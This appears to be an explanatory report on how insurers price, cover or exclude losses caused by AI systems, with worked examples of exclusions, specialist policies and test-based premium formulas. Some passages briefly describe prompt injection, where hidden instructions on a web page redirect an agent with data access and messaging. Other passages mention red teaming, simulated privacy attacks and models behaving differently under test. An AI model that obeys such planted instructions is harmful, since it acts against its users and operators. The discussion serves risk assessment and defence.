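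Gallagher Re also surveyed insurance professionals, one in five of whom said that a client had an AI-related loss or claim in the previous year, and insurance had fully covered just over half of those losses, according to *Gallagher Re* (2026), a trade press summary. These figures are closer to what an underwriter wants because they include losses that never reached a newspaper or a court. But the respondents sell or manage insurance for many clients, so the share of companies that had a loss is much lower than one in five.

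How much higher depends on how many clients each respondent has. If each has *m* clients, every client has the same chance *p* of a loss, and losses are independent, the chance that at least one client has a loss is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m* = 0.20

If each respondent has 10 clients, *p* is about 2.2% a year; if each has 500, it is about 0.04%. If the average insured loss were $200,000, the expected loss per policy would be about $4,400 in the first case and $90 in the second. The survey is compatible with both estimates. The uncertainty is even wider because respondents may have missed AI losses or mistaken ordinary software failures for them. The figure for covered losses also doesn't show what share of the total dollar losses insurers paid, because it counts a small refund the same as a $25 million fraud.

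### Are losses growing more slowly than use?

Reported AI incidents rose by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers*. The rise could mean that the systems became more dangerous or that more people used them. Trout and colleagues try to separate the two in an appendix by dividing an index of incidents by an index of usage. Lawsuits rose about threefold, while spending on access to models through programming interfaces rose about 25-fold, and the ratio of incidents to usage fell to 12.1% of its starting level. Trout and colleagues also recalculate the result with one or two components left out to see how much it depends on any of them.

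Part of the fall may come from the delay between spending and lawsuits. Suppose every $1 million of spending leads to one lawsuit a year later, and spending is $10 million, $20 million and $80 million in three successive years. That produces 10 lawsuits in the second year and 20 in the third, so the number per $1 million of that year's spending falls from 0.5 to 0.25 even though the technology's safety hasn't changed. Delay lowers the ratio only when spending growth speeds up, which is plausible here. Trout and colleagues report that businesses' spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025, and they expect growth to accelerate.

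Even a real fall in lawsuits per dollar spent on AI may not reduce what an insurer pays out. If a customer spends 25 times as much on AI and the rate of lawsuits per dollar falls to 12.1% of its former level, the customer should still expect about three times as many lawsuits. An insurer that charges per policy, without asking about AI use, would collect the same premium for covering them.

The ratio also gives every lawsuit equal weight. If the average cost of a lawsuit rose more than about eightfold over the same period, the expected loss per dollar of spending would have increased despite the fall in frequency. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, citing the move from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025. This shows that a new and more serious kind of claim has appeared, but not how much the average cost of a lawsuit has changed.

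### How large is a typical loss?

Three of the five losses described above have a public dollar figure: about $600 for Air Canada, $25 million for Arup and $1.5 billion for Anthropic. Their average is about $508 million, or about $12.5 million without Anthropic's settlement. Underwriters would not calculate severity from three famous cases, and a longer list drawn from news reports would have the same weakness, because journalists choose cases that are unusually large or strange. Kenneally's incidents have no dollar figures but show a similar pattern, with harmful outputs making up a small share of the total but a disproportionately large share of the most severe confirmed cases.

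The insurance broker Gallagher, drawing on a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that AI incidents with direct financial losses above $1 million have increased steadily since November 2022. These data are better evidence that large losses occur than of how they compare with small ones, because small losses are less likely to be reported.

Amounts demanded in court are a poor guide to amounts paid. The solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google for at least $110 million over allegedly defamatory statements in its AI-written search summaries, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. A court might award all of that or nothing, and Google would still have legal costs if it won.

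Insurers can make up for some of this ignorance with a policy limit. If a separate policy with a $5 million limit had covered each of the three priced losses, the insurers would have paid at most $10 million in total, an average of about $3.3 million instead of $508 million. Arup would have had to pay the other $20 million itself, and Anthropic would have had to pay almost all of its settlement.

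## Which AI losses do policies cover or exclude today?

For many AI losses, coverage depends on a few words in the contract. As of late 2026, policies fall into three groups. Many older policies don't mention AI, so they may cover AI losses that the insurer never priced. This is called silent AI cover. Others exclude some or all AI losses. A few new products offer affirmative cover, which names AI losses and promises to pay for them. One company can hold policies from all three groups at once.

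Silent AI resembles silent cyber, the hidden exposure that NotPetya revealed in property policies. Leung and colleagues think silent AI raises a harder question, because AI can be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to cause it, the product that failed, or just part of the background.

### One piece of bad advice, four policies

Imagine that an American pool supply retailer uses an AI agent to answer customers' questions. The agent tells a homeowner to mix two cleaning products, and the mixture releases a toxic gas. The homeowner spends a week in hospital and sues for $400,000. The same agent tells a hotel to close its pool for six weeks after a treatment, when two days would have been enough. The hotel sues for $40,000 in lost bookings.

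The retailer would first look at its general liability policy, which pays damages for bodily injury and property damage. If the policy doesn't mention AI, it probably covers the homeowner's claim. It does not cover the hotel's claim, because the hotel lost only money. If the insurer has added a generative AI exclusion, it can refuse the homeowner's claim as well.

Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O), by contrast pays for financial losses caused by mistakes in a service but often excludes bodily injury. The hotel's claim falls within this coverage if the policy counts advice as one of the retailer's insured services. In *Old Policies for New Technology*, the law firm Ropes & Gray considers the version written for technology companies more relevant than cyber insurance to wrong AI answers, but warns that payment is not assured. The policy's drafters did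 not have in mind a model whose answers vary by chance, and insurers are adding exclusions.

The retailer's cyber policy is unlikely to help. Nobody broke in or stole data, and Ropes & Gray describes such a loss as an operational error rather than a cyber incident. That could change if an attacker had hidden the dangerous instructions on a web page that the agent read, a technique known as prompt injection. The retailer and its insurer might then dispute whether this counted as unauthorised access to a computer system.

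An AI liability policy could cover both claims. Testudo, one of the specialist sellers, plans a policy that covers financial losses from errors in AI outputs and injuries to people who rely on those outputs, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big "I", an association of American insurance agents.

| Policy | Injured homeowner | Hotel that lost bookings |
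|---|---|---|
| General liability, silent on AI | Probably covered | Not covered |
| General liability with a broad generative AI exclusion | Probably excluded | Not covered |
| Professional liability, silent on AI | Often excluded as bodily injury | Covered if advice is an insured service |
| Professional liability with an exclusion for all AI | Excluded | Excluded |
| Cyber | Unlikely without an attack | Unlikely without an attack |
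| AI liability of Testudo's type | Covered | Covered |

The retailer may also lose sales if it has to switch the agent off. Liability insurance does not cover this because the loss is the retailer's own. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026), a law firm's guide for policyholders, argues that cyber or property insurance may pay for some interruptions involving AI, such as the failure of a logistics platform.

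### What the exclusions say

Most American general liability insurers build their policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. ISO published its generative AI exclusions in July 2025 for use from January 2026. Each insurer decides whether to attach them.

The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and some copyright claims over advertisements. CG 40 48 excludes only this last category, so the policy would still cover the homeowner's claim but not one from a person the agent defamed. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI from a separate type of policy, which covers harm from products a company has sold or work it has finished.

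The forms define generative AI as any machine-learning system that can "create content or responses". The retailer's agent clearly qualifies, but other systems may not. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that lets a whole run of defective products leave a factory. The system only sorts products, so the manufacturer could argue that it isn't generative. Big "I" supports that reading by distinguishing systems that process data to make decisions from systems that create new content, but the insurer could argue that a "pass" result counts as a response under the forms' definition.

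W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, avoids that question by excluding AI of every kind. Its "absolute" exclusion is for professional liability, directors' and officers' liability (D&O, which covers claims against a company's managers) and fiduciary liability (which covers people who run benefit plans) policies. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the central clause, which excludes claims based on the "actual or alleged use" of AI, or on its development or deployment, by anyone, even if the policyholder never used AI.

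According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the clause also excludes claims over a policyholder's failure to recognise content that somebody else made with AI. A D&O insurer with this wording could refuse to pay if shareholders sued a company's directors because a deepfake had fooled an employee, as one did at Arup. It could probably also refuse claims over lawsuits by investors who say a company misled them about its AI. Policyholder Pulse lists a case against the data company Innodata among these lawsuits.

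### How much AI does it take?

The ISO forms exclude losses "arising out of" generative AI, and how much they exclude depends on how close a connection those words require. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a building contractor who uses AI for a single estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could still apply.

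The connection between AI and the loss is strong if a contractor's AI tool undercounted the bolts for a balcony and the balcony fell. It is very weak if the contractor used AI only to write the email confirming the appointment, then dropped a hammer on the client's foot. Cases in between are harder. For example, the tool might have priced the job too low, so the contractor rushed to avoid a loss and a worker forgot the bolts.

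American courts often read "arising out of" as requiring only a loose causal link. But they tend to read exclusions narrowly and to resolve ambiguity against the insurer that chose the words, and how they balance these tendencies varies by state. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal in July 2026, knew of no leading case on the new AI exclusions and expected the first disputes to concern D&O and professional liability.

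The facts of a claim may be as hard to settle as the law. Erin Kenneally told Hinton that people underestimate how hard it is to tell whether AI caused a loss, because companies have embedded AI in so much of their work. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, but a contractor, for example, may have no record of which figures in an estimate came from a chatbot.

A broad reading would also remove more cover every year. If a company uses AI in some part of every job, its general liability policy could lose most of its value. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports a warning from John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh works for insurance buyers, so it has a reason to object. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms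 at Verisk, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions an underwriter might refuse to insure the customer at all. For a contractor, a policy without AI cover is better than no policy, provided the insurer reads the exclusion narrowly.

### How many policies contain an exclusion?

Nobody has published that number. American insurers must file many of their policy forms with state regulators. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions in these filings up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. They covered 49 states and the District of Columbia.

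The headline of a later article, Rosanes's *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026), treats these records as policies, but the number of records does not show how many policies carry the exclusion. An insurer that files one exclusion for two kinds of policy in 50 jurisdictions creates 100 records, so about 24 such insurers would account for all 2,369. Each insurer might then attach the exclusion to every policy it sells or to none.

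An insurer may file a form that it doesn't yet plan to use, so that it has approval and can later apply the exclusion only to customers who look risky. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* calls such a form a "back-pocket tool". Lam did not know how many insurers had adopted the ISO forms. Testudo's co-founder George Lewin-Smith had predicted that 95% would adopt them immediately, but Testudo sells cover to replace what the forms exclude.

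The filings show that large insurers are preparing. Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway, AIG and Berkley had all filed ISO's forms or their own equivalents by April 2026. The data firm Insuraviews, whose figures Big "I" reports, examined filings from January to late April and found that seven insurers had made more than 60% of those on generative AI. State regulators had approved about 41% and rejected fewer than 1%. The presenters took this as a sign of acceptance, but more than half had been neither approved nor rejected. Regulators' objections included vague definitions, excessive breadth and conflicts with state AI laws.

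About 40% of the generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a company has used up its main liability cover. A company that checks only its main policy would miss these exclusions. If the pool retailer has $1 million of main cover that doesn't mention AI and $9 million of excess cover that excludes it, the retailer would have to pay $2 million of a $3 million injury claim itself.

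Insurers could also receive claims under silent policies years after they stop selling them, because most general liability policies apply to injuries that happen during the policy year, including when the victim sues later. If the homeowner breathes the gas in 2026 and sues in 2028, the 2026 policy applies, even if the insurer added an exclusion in 2027.

### Germany and Britain

Silent cover still appears to be common in Germany, where the broker Aon believes that many liability policies cover AI losses without mentioning them (Fiedler 2026, *KI-Risiken sind in vielen Haftpflichtpolicen noch „silent“ mitversichert*). Much of the wording dates from a time when AI played little or no role in business. There is no public count to check Aon's judgement against, because EU law does not let supervisors require insurers to submit ordinary commercial wording for approval.

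The new product liability law makes this silence more expensive for insurers. An insurer that has not changed a software company's policy may have to pay claims it did not consider when setting the premium. Aon expects insurers to revise their industrial liability terms and add rules on digital products.

Competition may slow the spread of AI exclusions. Aon describes the German market for industrial liability insurance in 2026 as friendly to customers, with moderate premiums, some price cuts and extra capacity for companies with unremarkable risks. An insurer that added a broad AI exclusion on its own could lose those customers. Insurers are more cautious about drug makers, car manufacturers and companies with a lot of American business, so exclusions might appear in their policies first.

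Some British insurers are replacing implied AI cover with explicit cover in major commercial policies, while American insurers remain focused on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. Explicit cover gives customers more certainty and helps underwriters identify what to price, much as Lloyd's rule on cyber losses did.

### The products that name AI

Several of the best-known AI policies come from managing general agents such as Armilla, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and Testudo. These firms design and sell policies on behalf of insurers, often syndicates at Lloyd's, which bear the losses. The table below draws on the catalogue of Leung and colleagues.

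| Seller or insurer | Launch | What the product is for |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | 2018 | Backing a developer's guarantee that its model will perform as promised |
| Armilla | April 2025 | Liability for model errors and failures of AI agents, up to $25 million since January 2026 |
| AIUC | July 2025 | Liability for AI agents' false statements, copyright infringement and data leaks, up to $50 million |
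| Testudo | January 2026 | Liability of mid-sized companies for the AI they use |
| HSB, a subsidiary of Munich Re | March 2026 | AI liability of small businesses |
| Coalition | December 2025 | The cost of responding to a deepfake |

Lloyd's syndicates also sell cover under their own names. Hiscox and Chaucer focus on hallucinations, while Tokio Marine Kiln has extended its insurance for intellectual property disputes to AI. Apollo's syndicate, ibott, covers autonomous systems. In March 2026, it announced a facility with Marsh for Uber's self-driving rides.

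Other insurers add AI coverage to existing policies. Jia and colleagues describe an extension to AXA XL's cyber insurance for companies that run their own generative AI projects. It covers data poisoning (tampering with the data used to train a model), negligent use of material without permission, and breaches of the EU's AI Act. In China, the state-owned insurer PICC is piloting a policy for copyright infringement by AI-generated content.

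The published limits of $25 million and $50 million are maximums, and a small company would normally buy much less. Those maximums would comfortably cover both claims against the pool retailer but only a small part of a settlement like Anthropic's. Kenneally calls the specialist products "usually pretty narrow", with limits that can be low for the risk. Kenneally's company would benefit if underwriters took on more AI risk, but the product descriptions support the claim that cover is narrow. Coalition's deepfake product, for example, pays for the response to a fraud, but recovering the stolen money may still depend on a separate crime policy.

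Coverage also depends on the buyer's position in the supply chain. Testudo accepts companies that use other firms' generative AI but planned at first to decline developers, including companies that customise an existing model. It said technology E&O insurance already covered them. Leung and colleagues report that such insurance often excludes or underinsures AI that a company built itself, so a small firm that adapts a model could lack adequate cover from either source.

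Testudo's policy is also "claims-made", meaning it covers claims brought while the policy is in force. If the retailer bought the policy in 2026 and let it lapse in 2027, it would normally have no cover when the homeowner sued in 2028. A company that replaces an ordinary general liability policy with this kind of cover has to keep renewing it to stay covered.

According to Rosanes, contractors had no "admitted" product (one from an insurer licensed in the customer's state) to fill the gap left by the new exclusions. By contrast, companies could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO excluded cyber losses from general liability. Several AI products are "surplus lines" policies from insurers without a state licence, and customers may have less protection if such an insurer fails.

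### Fifty-five threats and 26 products

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market. They listed 55 ways AI can cause a loss, from hallucinations to the theft of a model, and 26 insurance products or wordings: 14 affirmative products, 6 older types of policy such as cyber and D&O, and 6 kinds of exclusion. Pairing each loss with each product or wording produced a table with 1,430 cells.

Three people independently marked each cell as affirmative, silent, excluded or without a public position, using public documents such as product pages, regulatory filings and press reports. Language models helped find sources and check consistency, but people made the final decisions. When they disagreed, they discussed the evidence and, if doubt remained, chose the more cautious label.

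The coders found no position in 969 cells, often because the product was unrelated to the threat. Of the other 461, they marked 243 (52.7%) as affirmative, 127 (27.5%) as silent and 91 (19.7%) as excluded.

The first figure is an upper bound because the coders accepted marketing language. They counted a cell as affirmative if a product page contained the phrase "covers AI hallucination", even though the contract might add a low sublimit or a condition that few claims would meet. They also counted broad phrases such as "AI agent failure" as covering any threat that plausibly fitted. If coders read the contracts and reclassified one in three affirmative cells as silent, the affirmative share would fall to 35% and the silent share would rise to 45%.

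The coders treated exclusions more strictly. They counted CG 40 47 and its companion ISO forms as excluding only the three threats that the public wording directly captured, but counted Berkley's absolute exclusion as excluding 39. If courts read the ISO forms as broadly as Berkley's exclusion, 36 more cells would count as exclusions and the affirmative share would fall below half. The dispute over "arising out of" therefore affects the map as well as individual claims.

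The percentages also depend on which items the study included. More than half of the 26 were affirmative products, and four of those (from AIUC, Coalition, Armilla and Testudo) supplied 137 of the 243 affirmative cells. A new product with a handful of customers counts as much as the whole category of standard cyber insurance. The study shows which kinds of AI loss a determined buyer might insure, but it does not estimate what share of total AI losses insurers would pay.

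Leung and colleagues derive four tiers of threats from the table. The first contains threats that several products claim to cover, including hallucinations, copyright infringement, leaked data, model drift and bias. The second contains mostly threats with silent cover, such as employees using AI without permission or an attacker running up a company's AI bill. The third contains threats that insurers have chosen to exclude, and it overlaps with the first. Berkley excludes hallucinations but Armilla covers them, so an exclusion does not prove that a risk is uninsurable.

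The fourth tier lies outside ordinary private insurance and contains three very different cases:

- An AI agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send messages out is open to an attacker who hides instructions in that content. The researchers recommend removing one of the three abilities before thinking about insurance.
- Executives sometimes exaggerate their company's use of AI to investors. Insurers have long refused to cover deliberate false statements on any subject.
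- Thousands of companies may depend on one model that fails. No product in the study covers the accumulated losses of many insurers, and the researchers consider this the only new problem of the three.

The study rates the first tier most favourably. It finds that hallucinations meet all six of its insurability criteria, including a probability and cost that insurers can assess, partly because several insurers quote a price, yet none of these insurers has published a claims history. A quoted price is poor evidence that anyone has measured the risk, since Knight's underwriters also quoted prices for coronation insurance.

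### Would companies pay for it?

Jia and colleagues report that in February 2025 the Geneva Association surveyed 600 people with influence over their company's insurance, 100 in each of the United States, China, Japan, Germany, France and Britain. More than 90% wanted cover for generative AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. They most wanted to insure cybersecurity risks, followed by liability to customers and suppliers. Interest was strongest in the United States and China and weaker in Germany, France and Japan.

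The survey included only companies that already used generative AI and had recently bought insurance, so the 90% figure does not represent businesses in general. Respondents could also say yes to a hypothetical policy without having to buy it.

Whether 10% is enough depends on the risk. If the pool retailer pays $20,000 a year for liability insurance, 10% more is $2,000, which leaves $1,500 for claims if a quarter goes to expenses. The earlier rough estimates, based on a survey of insurance professionals, put the expected AI loss per policy between $90 and $4,400 a year. The $1,500 would be ample at the low end and would cover about a third of expected claims at the high end. Small companies may not pay even 10% more. Fewer than 40% of those with under 50 employees were willing to, compared with over 70% of larger companies.

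Companies that used generative AI heavily, or had already suffered a serious failure, were the most interested in cover. An insurer that charged every customer the same extra 10% would probably face adverse selection, attracting more of these companies than it expected.

More than 60% of the medium-sized and large companies believed their existing insurance covered generative AI risks. Many may have been right in February 2025, when silent cover was the norm and ISO had not yet published its exclusions. Kenneally thinks many companies have since lost this protection without noticing. A company that still believes it is covered has little reason to buy an AI policy, and may discover the exclusion only when it makes a claim.

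## Can testing an AI system replace a claims history?

Insurers use claims histories to learn how often other people's systems have failed. A test measures how often a particular system fails, and it can produce thousands of results in a day. Some sellers of AI insurance therefore use test results to set prices while they wait for claims data.

### Munich Re's performance guarantees

Munich Re's aiSure has worked this way since 2018, when its first policy covered a fraud detection model, according to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Banham (2022) reports in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* that few customers bought the product at first, but demand grew and Munich Re formed a dedicated team in 2021.

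A developer can use aiSure to back a promise to its customers. In an example from Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI*, a developer guarantees that its model will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions, and Munich Re pays for the losses if the model catches fewer. Companies can also insure models they use themselves. Munich Re describes a bank that wants to replace property valuers with its own AI and needs protection against lending too much on overvalued houses. Another version covers lawsuits, such as a claim that a university's admissions model discriminated against applicants.

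Michael Berger, then head of the team, explained in Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re’s Michael Berger* (2024) that the performance cover pays either for each error or once the error rate crosses an agreed threshold, whatever the reason. Nobody has to prove carelessness. The insurer and the customer also avoid arguing about whether a loss arose out of AI, because they have agreed in advance what to measure.

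*Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) reports that the insurer Mosaic now sells cover of up to €15 million, with a threshold set separately for each model. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that the threshold also depends on what the developer has promised its customer.

Suppose a fraud model faces 10,000 fraudulent transactions a year and past data suggest it misses 0.9% of them. The developer guarantees a miss rate of no more than 1%, and the insurer pays €1,000 for every miss beyond the hundredth. The insurer should expect 90 misses a year, with a standard deviation of about 9, so the model will exceed the guaranteed rate by chance in roughly 13% of years. The expected payout is about €700 a year. But if fraudsters change their methods and the true miss rate rises to 1.2%, the expected payout will be about €20,000.

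Munich Re has paid claims for both kinds of failure. In one claim Berger described, a fraud model by chance received more difficult cases than its training data contained. In another, the underlying data changed, the client's monitoring did not catch the change quickly enough, and the client took a couple of months to restore the model's performance. Berger's team had not seen a loss caused by a data scientist's mistake.

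To estimate the error rate, Munich Re first examines how the developer built, monitors and updates the model, then analyses the model's past performance. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), a presentation by one of the team's underwriters, lists what this analysis covers, including stress tests and how performance varies over time and between subsets of the data. A model that is right 99% of the time overall may do much worse on one group of customers.

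Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023), including researchers from Munich Re and the University of Oxford, show in *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* how to avoid underestimating a model's failure rate. Suppose the bank's valuation model fails whenever its valuation is more than 10% away from the sale price. The bank tests the model on 1,000 past sales that it did not use for training, and 30 valuations fail. In a simple version of the method, the insurer counts the new house as one more failure, which gives 31 in 1,001, or about 3.1%. On average this estimate will not be below the true failure rate, provided that future houses resemble the past ones.

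### A premium formula for AI agents

A fraud model has one task and a clear right answer. An AI agent can do many things, and people may disagree about whether it did them well. Trout and colleagues propose to price agents from tests anyway, with a formula they call schematic:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

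Imagine an energy supplier whose chatbot answers questions about bills. A wrong answer costs the supplier €50 on average in credits and staff time.

The probability comes from a performance evaluation, which tests the system on the kind of work it will do. The supplier asks the chatbot 10,000 realistic questions and finds 20 wrong answers, an error rate of 0.2%. Chance affects this result, as it affects the number of warehouse fires in a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12% to 0.31%. The method used to calculate it gives a range that contains the true rate in at least 95% of such tests.

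Exposure is the amount of use. If customers ask one million questions a year, the supplier should expect 2,000 wrong answers, costing €100,000. Given the interval for the error rate, the expected loss is between about €61,000 and €154,000. A test with 100,000 questions and 200 errors would narrow that range to between about €87,000 and €115,000.

Insurers usually estimate exposure from a company's revenue or staff numbers. Trout and colleagues would prefer to measure AI use directly, for example by counting requests to the model, much as some motor insurers record how far and how well a customer drives. Trout's employer, AIUC, has heard from partners that AI use typically jumps when a company moves from a trial to full operation, which would make a premium fixed during the trial far too low.

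The €50 for severity is easy to find in the supplier's accounts, but larger losses are harder to estimate. Trout and colleagues suggest using insurers' private claims data and the cost of similar incidents that didn't involve AI. For example, the owner of a chatbot that reproduces a copyrighted article faces much the same claim as if an employee had copied it. They also suggest finding the upper limit of severity through red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. But the worst failure the testers produce only shows that a loss can be at least that bad, because a more patient attacker may find a worse one.

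The system factor adjusts the price for features such as human oversight, the agent's freedom to act and its safeguards. Trout and colleagues point out that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security. The sector factor raises the price where mistakes cost more, as in financial services. The accumulation factor adds to the price because one cause could produce losses for many policyholders at once.

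If the system factor is 0.9, the sector factor 1.2, the accumulation factor 1.1 and the profit margin 10%, the premium is €100,000 × 0.9 × 1.2 × 1.1 ÷ 0.9, or €132,000. The formula has no term for expenses. Including expenses of a quarter of the premium, as in the warehouse example, lowers the divisor to 0.65 and raises the premium to about €183,000. After expenses, the insurer has about €137,000 left for claims, which is enough if the error rate is 0.2% but not if it is 0.31%.

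An underwriter using the formula could count the same thing twice. If the supplier ran its tests with a filter that blocks doubtful answers, the 0.2% already reflects the filter, and a discount for it would make the premium too low. Similarly, the €50 may already include the higher cost of mistakes in the energy business.

The supplier's interval also assumes 10,000 independent tests. Researchers often repeat the same questions instead, because a model's answers vary. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference*, for example, uses 90 prompts to produce 9,000 answers per model. Suppose the supplier asks 100 different questions 100 times each, and all 20 errors come from a single question. Finding one troublesome question in 100 is much weaker evidence about the questions it did not ask than finding 20 errors in 10,000 independent tests. If the model would also get other troublesome questions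 wrong a fifth of the time, the expected loss could be between about €2,500 and €545,000.

Test results also depend on how an error is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that the ratio between models' failure rates changed with the definition of failure. An insurer and a customer therefore need to agree on what counts as a wrong answer before they can agree on a price. The paper also warns that models with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in the number of failures to expect in use.

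### The failure that never appears in the tests

Suppose the chatbot could also cause a €10 million loss by telling a customer who smells gas to wait until morning, but never gave that answer in the 10,000 tests. If the true rate were 0.03%, the chance of seeing no such failures would still be about 5%, so the supplier cannot confidently rule out a rate that high. At one million uses a year, 0.03% would mean 300 such losses, or €3 billion.

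Nobody expects one chatbot to cause almost six gas explosions a week, but that confidence comes from knowledge of gas, customers and chatbots rather than from the tests. The next table shows how many failure-free tests the supplier would need to be equally confident from testing alone.

| Tests without a failure | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Losses per million uses | Expected loss at €10 million each |
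|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | €3 billion |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3 | €30 million |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 0.01 | €100,000 |

Even at one cent each, 300 million tests would cost €3 million, which is 30 times the yearly loss they are meant to rule out.

The supplier can do much better by testing the danger directly. If one question in 10,000 is about a gas leak, customers ask roughly 100 such questions a year. If the supplier put 10,000 different gas leak questions to the chatbot and it answered all of them safely, the upper limit would fall to 0.03 dangerous answers a year. That is an expected loss of €300,000 a year, even if every dangerous answer led to an explosion. But testers can only target a failure that somebody has thought of, and property insurers had not thought of NotPetya.

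Researchers have also tried to predict rare failures from near misses. They estimate how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, rather than just counting the bad answers. The probability is tiny for most questions and larger for a few. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the pattern among the riskiest test questions to forecast how risky the worst questions would be in a much larger set. Hydrologists do something similar when they estimate a 200-year flood from 50 years of river levels.

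*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) checked such a forecast on 7,725 questions (309 originals with 25 paraphrases each). Estimates from 30% of the questions reliably approximated the risk in the other 70%. This is encouraging, but both groups came from the same collection, and a customer may ask something that resembles none of the 309 originals. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* acknowledges that its forecasts depend on how well test questions represent later ones.

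Knowing the policy limit isn't enough to set a premium. If a €5 million policy covers the gas leak failure and the insurer knows only that 10,000 tests found no such failures, it could justify almost any premium up to €5 million. Trout accepts that pricing the risk of an individual frontier AI company is very hard, but argues that a crude estimate of catastrophic costs is still better than letting companies play them down. This argument supports charging a premium but doesn't provide a way to calculate it.

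### Gallagher Re's case against benchmarks

In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re criticised the evaluations available to insurers. Pocock, its head of cyber security, wrote that methods for benchmarking AI, which compare models on a fixed set of tasks, would need to evolve significantly. According to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026), the broker's report calls these tools "not designed to predict real-world loss".

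Part of the problem is that the best models all score near the maximum on benchmarks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, scores about 98% on the programming benchmark HumanEval, according to the report. If every applicant uses a model that scores this high, the underwriter can't use the scores to tell which applicant is riskier. Developers also increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. And a benchmark doesn't show whether many customers' systems would fail together.

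These are good objections to benchmarks, but Trout and colleagues call benchmarks blunt instruments, suited only to a first comparison. For pricing, they want to take the probability from tests of the customer's own system. Global Reinsurance reports that the broker Gallagher Re wants much the same thing: tests with real inputs, under attack and over time, that measure how often a system hallucinates and how consistent its decisions are. The two sides disagree less about what insurers should measure than about whether anyone measures it well enough yet.

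Gallagher Re also worries about models that outsiders cannot test. Its example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic at first released only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Pocock argues that without independent evaluation, insurers would charge for uncertainty instead of risk. This matters most to the developer's insurer. An insurer of a selected partner could ask that partner to let a tester try its finished system, although the tester still could not examine the model separately.

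Thorough testing also costs money. According to the broker's report, running one broad set of benchmarks on Claude Opus 4.6 costs just under $5,000. That would be reasonable for a policy with a €183,000 premium, but not for a small shop that pays €2,000.

### When customers or models change

A test measures one version of a system on one set of questions, so its results can become outdated if either changes. Suppose 90% of the energy supplier's questions are simple, with an error rate of 0.1%, and the other 10% are about refunds, with an error rate of 1.1%. This gives the overall error rate of 0.2% found in the test. If refund questions grow to 40% of the total after a price rise, the overall error rate rises to 0.5% and the expected loss rises from €100,000 to €250,000, even though the chatbot is no worse at either kind of question.

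Statisticians call this covariate shift. Prosiegel distinguishes it from concept drift, in which the right answer changes. If the supplier introduces a new tariff and nobody updates the chatbot, answers that were correct in the test become wrong.

Models change too, often without the customer's involvement. If the supplier built its chatbot on another company's model, an update to that model could suddenly raise the error rate. Munich Re therefore limits generative AI cover to one specified task with clearly defined inputs, and monitors the model continuously. If the underlying model gets significantly worse, Munich Re may pause the cover, change the guaranteed threshold or charge more. These terms keep the insurer's price in line with the risk, but a pause would leave the customer uninsured when losses had become more likely.

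Trout and colleagues recommend repeating the tests regularly, for example every quarter, and obtaining data from model providers about which model version a customer uses and what the customer's agents do. An insurer could then see before the next renewal that an agent had started giving financial advice instead of answering billing questions. Customers may not want to share this data, since an insurer could use it to dispute a claim.

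### Attackers and models that behave differently under test

Munich Re proposes to estimate the frequency of privacy violations by simulating a large number of attacks and counting how many succeed. If one attack in 1,000 succeeds, the measured success rate is 0.1%, but a criminal who discovers which attack works can use it every time. The number of losses then depends on how many criminals know about the attack and what they stand to gain, which the test does not measure. Trout and colleagues concede that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse. An underwriter can still use the result to make the customer fix the weakness before the policy starts.

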